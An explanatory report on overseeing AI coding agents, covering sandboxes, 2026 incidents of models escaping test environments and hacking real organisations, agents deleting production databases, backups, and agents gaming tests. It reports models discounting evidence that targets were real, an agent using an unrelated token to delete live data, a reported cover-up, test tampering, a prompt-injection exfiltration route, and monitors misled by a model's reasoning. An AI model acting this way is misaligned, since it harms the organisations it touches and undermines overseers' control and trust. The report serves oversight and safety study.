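Many developers never turn a sandbox on. Of the six coding tools that Zhong and colleagues compared, only Codex and Cursor enabled one by default. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot left users to turn it on, and OpenCode had none. In the 41 reports where Zhong and colleagues blame the sandbox, it was absent or had been defeated. Like the study's other counts, this number doesn't measure how often failures happen.

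Users often have a practical reason for turning protection off. Some sandboxes stopped agents from running test suites or using graphics processors. Gemini CLI blocked all access to files outside the project, which prevented agents from installing the libraries they needed. Some users responded by disabling every safeguard instead of finding the one setting that caused the problem.

Users can also let commands run outside the sandboxes that are on by default. When a command fails inside one, Codex and Cursor ask the user whether to run it again without the sandbox. This is useful if the sandbox has blocked something harmless, but the user sees the same question when it has blocked something dangerous, and has to tell the two apart.

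Anthropic decided that Claude Cowork's users, who mostly aren't programmers, shouldn't have to make that judgement. The first version ran the entire agent in the virtual machine, with no program outside that could grant an exception. If the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't respond at all, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model out of the virtual machine and kept the code the agent runs inside it.

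### What gets out of a working sandbox

A sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it. The agent needs write access to the project folder to do any work, so it can still delete valuable files there. It can also leak passwords stored there if it has any route to the network.

Most agents have a route out of their sandbox. Operators often give them an allowlist, a list of the network addresses they may contact. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload the user's documents to a stranger's account on that service. The filter let the documents through because it checked only the address, which was on the list. Anthropic changed the filter to check whose session each request belongs to. The company now regards an entry on the list as permission to use everything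 the address offers.

The virtual machine worked as designed in that case, and the flaw was in the filter Anthropic had built around it. Anthropic reports that, across its products, widely used isolation software has held up, while the company's own additions have been weaker.

Isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. Companies often install security software that monitors the programs on employees' computers, but this software detects Claude Cowork's virtual machine as a single program and can't inspect what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards, but acknowledges that the logs don't replace live monitoring.

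### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Of these companies, Anthropic has published the most detailed account of its cases. Its models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The company runs these tests before release to measure how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, so it leaves off the safeguards against hacking that its released products have.

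The prompts described a fictional scenario and stated that the model had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew about the open connection. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

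Anthropic found four incidents, involving four models and seven test runs. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What it did outside the test | What it made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in a public software library, then entered a security company's systems | Repeatedly described the environment as a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
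| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Eventually concluded that they were real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet analysed this case in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and added clearer signs that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.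 The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued when researchers reran the same situation.

Both explanations matter, but the containment failure is simpler. These environments relied on a network setting to keep the models contained, and nobody had checked it. Telling the models they had no internet access did not block their access, and it gave them a reason to dismiss evidence that they were online. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It also says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests could have exposed the error sooner.

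The problem went unnoticed for months. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't start looking until late July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case. The first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January incident, which staff found in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. A later search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

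The harmful package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The test machines were disposable, but deleting them would not have removed the package from any of those systems. The library's own security system, which belonged to an outside organisation, took the package down.

Correct network settings would not have prevented every incident that summer. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a UK AI Security Institute test after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

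Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta have also confirmed that their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Johnson adds that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. No published count supports a number that high, but it is hard to rule out given the months of silence before Anthropic's search.

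### What US agencies now recommend

In October 2026, three US agencies responded with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which is responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the agencies say the practices may also suit those that deploy such agents.

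To contain agents, the agencies recommend giving them only the access they need and running them on machines that the organisation discards after one use. Network access should follow a strict allowlist where possible and pass through a monitored gateway. Instructions should state the limits of the task, which Anthropic's prompts had not done. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to test their controls before relying on them. Testing the controls should reveal mistakes like the open connection in Anthropic's tests.

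To prepare for shutting down an agent, organisations should decide in advance how to respond to particular events, build ways to block or terminate the agent quickly, automate the response, and hold drills. Johnson reports that the guidance warns against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Following this advice would change current practice. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor agents because there is too much data for people to read.

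When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the records of its incidents, the ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation.

The agencies want organisations to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. They also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. A clean snapshot is not enough for a safe restart, because it restores only the machine and does not fix faults in the surrounding network.

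## What can transactions and backups take back?

Reverting the shop's faulty checkout code doesn't correct a day of wrong order totals, because the orders are stored in a database, outside Git. A database can cancel a change made in a transaction before it becomes final, and a backup can restore data afterwards.

### How a transaction works

A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. Suppose the shop's books show £900 in its main account and £150 in its refund account, and an agent moves £100 from the first to the second. The transfer takes two updates, one to each balance. Without a transaction, a crash between the updates could leave the main account at £800 and the refund account still at £150, with £100 missing from the books.

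To prevent this, the agent's program tells the database to begin a transaction. The database writes each change to a log on disk before it alters the permanent copy of the balances. After both updates, the program asks the database to commit. The database adds a commit record to the log, and the transfer is final once that record is on disk. Until then, the program can ask for a rollback, and the database restores the old balances. The table shows a transfer that fails halfway.

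| Moment | Main account | Refund account | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transaction begins | £900 | £150 | The start of the transfer |
| The first update runs | £800 | £150 | The main account's change from £900 to £800 |
| The computer crashes | £800 | £150 | Nothing more |
| The database restarts | £900 | £150 | No commit record, so the database cancels the first update |

If the crash had come just after the commit record was written, the database would have completed the transfer when it restarted, leaving balances of £800 and £250. The details vary by database; SQLite, a small one built into many apps, normally saves a copy of the old data before changing it and restores that copy after a failure.

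Under most databases' usual settings, everyone else sees £900 and £150 until the commit. A transaction therefore stages changes briefly, but it is rarely a good place for a person to review an agent's work. While it stays open, the database may make other users wait to change the same balances, so a transaction left open over lunch could hold up every refund.

Transactions also protect only against half-finished changes. The shop can add rules, such as a ban on negative balances, and the database will reject a transfer that breaks one. But if the agent sends the £100 to the wrong account, both updates succeed and the database commits the transfer.

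### Why rollback ends at the commit

After a commit, other people rely on the new balances. A colleague might pay a £240 refund out of the £250, and erasing the transfer would then leave the refund account £90 overdrawn. Databases therefore don't let a program roll back a transaction it has committed. To reverse the transfer, somebody has to make a second one in the opposite direction, and the books show both transfers.

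Many database tools autocommit, which means they commit each statement as soon as it succeeds unless the programmer has explicitly begun a transaction. This suits a person typing one command at a time, who might otherwise forget to commit and lose the work, but it suits an agent less well. If the agent moves the £100 in two tool calls, each update may be its own transaction, and a failure between them loses the money again.

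Rollback also came too late in Waghmare and Sufi's SQLite tests, because the tool committed each update before it returned a result. The table includes the results of other ways the researchers tried to undo changes, in some cases after a simulated colleague had worked on the same data.

| What the agent did | What a colleague did next | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a row | Nothing | Rollback | The agent's change stayed |
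| Changed a row | Nothing | Reverse update from saved values | The old value returned |
| Changed a row | Changed a different row | Reverse update from saved values | The old value returned and the colleague's change stayed |
| Changed a row | Changed the same row | Reverse update from saved values | Nothing happened and the colleague's value stayed |
| Created a table | Added a row to it | Deleting the table | The colleague's row disappeared |
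| Created a table | Added a row to it | Deleting the table only if nobody had used it | The table and the row stayed |

The reverse update was conditional, so it had no effect once a colleague had changed the same row. It also needed the old values, which the researchers' test program had saved because the SQLite tool does not.

Deleting the table was the most misleading failure. Suppose the agent creates a table for delivery complaints, a colleague records the first complaint, and the agent then undoes its work by deleting the table. The database looks exactly as it did before the agent started, but the complaint is gone. As with the text files, a check that only compares the result with the starting point would pass. Waghmare and Sufi tried each case on only two small databases.

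### Backups and point-in-time recovery

Once a mistake has been committed and nobody has saved the old values, the shop needs a backup, a copy of the database from an earlier moment. Two quantities describe how well a backup works:

- The recovery point is the moment to which the database returns. Any work after that moment is lost.
- The recovery time is how long it takes to get the system working again.

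Companies often set a target for each. The recovery point depends mainly on how often the database makes copies. Railway, a cloud hosting company, lets customers schedule a copy every day, week or month, according to its help page *Backups*. A shop could lose up to 24 hours of orders if it makes only daily copies, or 30 days of orders if it makes only monthly ones.

How long the copies last also matters. Railway keeps daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If an agent corrupts the delivery prices and nobody notices for ten days, every remaining daily copy contains the corrupted prices, and the shop has to go back to a weekly one.

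Point-in-time recovery reduces the loss by keeping the database's log as well as full copies. The database restores the last full copy, then replays the logged changes up to a chosen moment. Suppose the shop makes a full copy at 02:00, an agent wipes the customers' delivery addresses at 15:10, and someone notices at 15:40. Restoring the full copy alone would lose 13 hours and 40 minutes of work. Replaying the log up to 15:09 as well would bring back the addresses and lose only 31 minutes of work.

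Even those 31 minutes may include real orders. A more careful operator would restore the 15:09 version as a second database and copy only the addresses into the live one. That takes longer, and someone has to decide what to do about customers who entered a new address in the meantime. Restoring a shared file raises the same problem, but more people are likely to have made changes to the database.

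### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company whose software runs bookings and payments for car rental firms. The most detailed account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, wrote about 30 hours later.

According to Crane, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk that Railway hosted. To do that, it used a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, without knowing that it could also delete databases. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later Railway's system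 had deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held PocketOS's live data. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which includes an interview with Crane, reports that the volume had the same name in the test and live environments. That may explain the confusion, although the request identified the volume by a unique code.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. It is consistent with Crane's broader point that written rules need something else to enforce them.

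PocketOS's backups disappeared along with the volume. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

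Restoring one system from a backup doesn't return other systems to the same moment. After the old backup was restored, customers who had joined in the previous three months no longer had accounts in the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected it to take weeks to make the two systems agree.

Railway recovered the data. It says in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, that the customer is running again with all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery on 27 April in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), but didn't say in that post whether anything was missing. If Railway is right, no data was lost in the end, and the full recovery took up to three days. The recovery time mattered more to the rental firms, since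 getting the data back on Monday didn't help customers who had come for cars on Saturday.

This deletion would count as hard to recover under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, even if every record came back. PocketOS couldn't restore the data on its own and had to wait for Railway, which for more than a day could not say whether recovery was possible.

### A delay for people but not for programs

Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. When a customer deleted a volume through its dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, and the customer could cancel during that time. This delay was intended for people, and the agent bypassed it by using the API, the interface for programs, where deletions took effect at once. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts rely on the API to carry out commands immediately.

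Railway's staff knew about the difference. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked in a post on the company's help forum, *Postgress volume lost*, about recovering a live database after deleting the wrong volume through the API. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. Yet according to Crane, when PocketOS lost its data, Railway's chief executive wrote that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

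The company has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. This is a better fix than another warning because it works even when the agent is certain it is right. But it depends on someone noticing within two days, which is almost certain with a booking system in constant use and much less likely with an archive that people open twice a year.

Crane and Railway still disagree on two points, one of which is whether a token's access can be limited. Crane says that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab says that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access. Both can be partly right. A token limited to the test environment would probably have prevented the deletion, but none of the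 token types Abdelwahab describes could be limited to managing web addresses, which was all Crane wanted the token to do.

Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane says they were stored on the deleted volume and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The post doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery. In either case, PocketOS had no recent backup it could access on its own.

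### Three other losses

The table compares PocketOS with three other cases. The failures differ, and in the last case the broadcaster denies that AI was involved.

| Case | Missing safeguard | Whose account it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Limited credentials, a delay on deletion and a recent backup within the customer's reach | Crane and Railway, who agree on the deletion and recovery but not on all the causes |
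| Replit, July 2025 | An enforced boundary between development and the live database | The founder whose company lost the data |
| Supabase, July 2026 | A boundary between the test and live databases | The developer, in a post on Reddit |
| Swedish television series, October 2026 | A working backup | Unnamed sources blame an AI agent, and the broadcaster blames human error |

*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) describes a start-up founder's report that Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and then tried to cover it up. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* (danilchenko) adds that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The freeze was only an instruction, since the agent could still write to the live database. Separate credentials for development would have enforced it.

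*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's account of connecting Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's live Supabase database. The developer had allowed the agent to run commands and repair the database without asking.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. It ran Prisma's "migrate diff" command, which compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma can use a shadow database, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds from the project's saved instructions. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and started rebuilding them from outdated instructions. It never recreated two of the tables, because the instructions didn't include them.

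User records, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools disappeared. Within minutes the agent stopped and admitted to the developer that it had destroyed the database. It was more honest than the agents in most of the cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. Backups and copies stored elsewhere restored much of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild and refill parts of the site.

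An approval prompt might not have helped much here, because "diff" sounds like a harmless comparison. Waghmare and Sufi similarly warn that a database command starting with SELECT, the word for reading data, can also call a function that changes something.

Prisma has already made some of its commands safer. When a project's structure no longer matched its database, older versions offered to reset the database and warned that all data would be lost. Version 6.5 stopped offering this, and version 6.15 refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person consents. But the company says better warnings aren't enough, and the system should make it impossible to start catastrophic actions.

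In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, an article on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) goes further and blames such losses on tools, not agents. The article promotes a new version of Prisma, so Madden has a reason to say that better tools are the answer. The argument is partly right in the Supabase case. The agent chose the wrong address, but a tool that erases whatever database it is given makes that mistake far more damaging than it needs to be.

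The television case began with a report in the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an AI agent had wiped the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season of a Swedish reality* (2026) relays the newspaper's estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost.

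Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, later said its investigation had found human error at the production company and no AI involvement. TV4 isn't neutral, since it had commissioned a series from that company. But its findings are the only ones from a named organisation, so the case shouldn't count as an AI incident unless better evidence appears.

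The recovery problem was the same whoever deleted the files. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said the main problem was a backup that didn't work. The raw footage survived, so the editors could make the series again, but the premiere moved from 22 November to 2027. A company can easily have a broken backup and not know until it needs it, and the only way to be sure a backup works is to practise restoring from it.

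### Which safeguard fits which mistake?

None of these safeguards would have covered every case. A delay on deletion would have let PocketOS cancel the request within minutes, but it would not have helped the Supabase developer, because the command emptied the database without deleting it. Point-in-time recovery suits that kind of loss better, since the developer could have restored the tables to the minute before the command ran.

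Separate credentials for test and live databases stop a mistake before it reaches live data. If the agents' credentials had worked only on test databases, the PocketOS agent's wrong guess and the Supabase agent's wrong address would both have produced an error message. But developers sometimes want an agent to change live data, and then it needs credentials that let it do damage.

Backups are the most general protection, as long as the agent's credentials can't delete them too. Madden mentions another agent that deleted an Amazon database along with its snapshots. An operator can avoid this by keeping copies under a separate account that the agent can't use. Even then, a backup restores only the operator's own records. If the shop's agent corrupts the refund table and the shop pays customers the wrong amounts before anyone notices, restoring the table doesn't correct those payments.

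## What does a passing test suite tell an overseer?

Rollbacks and backups help only once someone has noticed an agent's mistake. Tests can reveal the mistake before the code reaches the shop's customers. Programmers write down what the software should do, and a machine checks each later change against that description.

### How automatic checks work

A test runs part of a program with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected answer. Programmers use several overlapping kinds, along with checks that don't run the program at all:

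- A unit test examines one small piece, such as the function that calculates a delivery charge.
- An integration test examines several pieces working together, such as the basket, the address form and the payment page.
- A regression test examines behaviour that already works, so that nobody breaks it unnoticed.
- A type check reads the code and looks for values of the wrong kind, such as a word where a calculation needs a number.

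Under continuous integration, a server runs a project's automated checks whenever someone proposes a change and shows the results beside the pull request. Once a person has decided what the correct result is, the server can check a thousand later changes against it with little extra effort, but only in the cases somebody thought to test.

### A wrong fix that passes

Suppose a basket costs £30 and delivery costs £4. The shop's program has a bug that adds another £4 each time the customer changes address. The agent's fix subtracts a single £4 if the customer has changed address, however many times. The project has two tests, one with no change of address and one with a single change. Both pass, but a customer who changes address twice is still charged £4 too much.

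| Changes of address | Correct total | Total before the fix | Total after the fix | Does a test cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £34 | £34 | £34 | Yes |
| One | £34 | £38 | £34 | Yes |
| Two | £34 | £42 | £38 | No |

Both tests pass, but a customer who changes address twice still pays £4 too much. The code also passes a type check, because every total is a number. Many teams also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. Coverage of the fix would be 100%, because the test with one address change runs every line of it.

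Researchers call a patch (a proposed code change) plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct only if it does what the software's users need. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use this distinction to audit 33 studies from more than a decade of research. They also warn that the software running the tests can fail. In one early experiment, the program under repair helped determine whether its own tests passed.

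### Tests that cover too little

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the old code, and the benchmark then runs tests the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, like the shop's test with one change of address. Others are regression tests, like the shop's test with no change of address.

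SWE-bench's tests come from the original pull requests, whose authors only needed to check their own fixes. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined 877 patches that had passed. According to Wu and colleagues, running all of the projects' own tests showed that 68 were wrong. Using additional tests, they found that 260 behaved differently from the human fix, though a difference isn't always an error. They inspected 77 of the 260, judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51.

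In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests, which rejected about 20% of the patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. One task involved passing a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it passed 25 patches that fail when the password is a number.

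*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the human fix. It found them for nearly a third of the passing patches, which left 58.2% of the tasks with a patch that passed both checks. Some of the differences may be harmless.

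Stronger tests can also reject good code. Before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found that 53 of the 500 tasks had new tests that depended on details of the human fix, and they revised those tests. The original benchmark's tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function with a specific name that did not appear in the issue.

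That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 5% to 10%. OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested had memorised some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that the company recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

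These percentages don't measure the rate of hidden faults in ordinary software work, where test suites vary widely. An overseer is also more likely to find out that a test is too strict than that it is too loose. Someone will probably investigate when a strict test delays a good change, but nobody has a reason to look again after a loose test lets a bad change through.

### Working code that maintainers would reject

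Code can do its job and still be a poor addition to a project if it is needlessly long, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something that no test covers. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

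The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Their reasons were poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project, and sometimes failure to fix the issue.

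The comparison disadvantages the agents because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to comments, but it also favors them because the maintainers ignored missing tests. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current models may do better. An earlier METR comparison used 18 harder tasks, one model and METR's own staff as reviewers, so its results aren't directly comparable.

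### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent may also treat passing the tests as the goal. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often this happens by altering tests to contradict the written task, so any agent that passed must have broken its instructions. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told not to change them and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong.

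GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on SWE-bench when one expected answer was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained programming problems with one wrong answer, it passed only 2.9%. The rates also depended heavily on the working conditions:

| Change in conditions | Tasks | Model | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
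| Stricter instructions | Large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Large projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Large projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | Large projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several attempts instead of one | Large projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

All the rows use tasks with contradictory tests, so the rates are for situations with no honest way to pass, which are much rarer in ordinary work. The rates still matter to an overseer, because a badly written test can put an agent in that position. The option to stop helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less than it helped OpenAI's models.

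Newer models do better on several measures, though the tests differ. Claude Mythos Preview gamed 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when its instructions forbade this, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on the model. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a broader test of whether a model exceeds its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

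A model that rarely takes shortcuts in a test may still take them in real work if it can tell the two apart. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and the model took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

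Anthropic's own figures also give reason for caution. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The company didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the company's own finding of no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

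### Standards that are harder to game

The simplest defence is to keep some tests where the agent can't see or edit them. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but the agents solved fewer ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance and prevented tampering, though some agents still found other ways to game them. A team can combine the two methods by giving the agent one read-only set of tests to work with and hiding another for the final check.

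The second set of tests is no longer independent once the agent revises its code in response to the results. Tests that an AI writes from the same issue are also weaker evidence, since they may repeat the agent's misreading of it. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which patches from two models were run against AI-written tests. Of the patches that passed, 21.8% of one model's and 33.0% of the other's failed the benchmark's withheld tests. Those shares rose to 25.5% and 35.9% after the models revised their code using the AI-written tests.

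Property-based testing replaces individual examples with a general rule. For the shop, the rule could be that the total equals the basket plus one delivery charge, however often the customer changes address. A tool then generates hundreds of cases and looks for one that breaks the rule. It would soon try two changes of address and expose the agent's mistake.

Generated test cases probably catch many wrong patches, judging by results from a related method that compares a patch with the human fix on random inputs. In a study of 638 patches to Java programs, the method flagged 274 of the 381 that earlier researchers had labelled wrong. It also flagged 16 of the 257 labelled correct. Inspection showed that ten of those 16 had been mislabelled and six were false alarms.

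#### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible case instead of a sample. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it. Ma and colleagues built specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 the correct specification raised its success rate on the hidden tests from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof software.

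When the agent had to write its own specification, it did no better than it had with no specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other AI models. They usually described part of the required behaviour correctly and left out the rest. The shop's specification might state the rule about changes of address but omit free delivery on orders over £50. A program that charged everybody for delivery could still be proved to meet that specification.

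The process that produced the correct specifications also had access to the human fix, which nobody has when a new bug appears. The proofs depend on assumptions about the existing code and on a translation from Python, both of which the researchers could test but not prove. AI is making proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But Fermat's theorem already had an exact statement to prove, unlike a complaint about delivery charges.

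#### Independent reviewers

Another reviewer, human or AI, can look for errors that the tests don't cover. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The researchers conclude that independent judges reading this evidence could have caught many of the errors, but they didn't test this. Contradictions are also easier to spot when one already knows that the run failed.

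Detecting deliberate gaming is harder in larger projects. AI monitors caught 86–89% of the gaming on ImpossibleBench's short problems, but only 42–65% on the tasks based on SWE-bench. In a project with many files, a monitor has more to read, and an agent can more easily give a plausible explanation for what it did.

### When there is no test to run

Outside programming, results often arrive late, and Haldar notes that in medicine they also vary unpredictably from patient to patient. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Overseers therefore have the weakest checks on work that agents also do less dependably.

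Automatic checks can still cover part of an open-ended task:

| Task | What a machine can check immediately | What takes time or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating a supply contract | Whether the price and terms stay within set limits | Whether the supplier would have accepted less |
| Writing a marketing plan | Whether the costs add up and fit the budget | Whether sales rise, and whether the plan caused the rise |
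| Suggesting a diagnosis | Whether a proposed drug conflicts with a recorded allergy | Whether the diagnosis is right |

The middle column is useful for preventing harm, but an agent could satisfy all of it and still do poor work. Organisations mostly rely on experts to judge the quality of the work. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole, which OpenAI acknowledges takes a lot of resources. Grading takes fewer resources with a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an AI model can score one by one.

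OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro offers some evidence on how well AI graders match experts. AI agents examined 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed every task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in the AI-assisted review, and their categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. The agents fell furthest short in spotting tests that covered too little, which the engineers found more than twice as often.

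The agreement is fairly good, but a person helped produce the AI-assisted result, and neither group looked at tasks the filter had skipped. The graders could also run the code. An AI scoring a negotiation or a marketing plan can't do that, so agreement may well be lower for those tasks.

Experts also disagree with each other. In a study that Wu and colleagues include, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgements on each, and all five agreed on only 118. An AI grader may therefore differ from one expert but match another, and matching the majority doesn't prove it is right.

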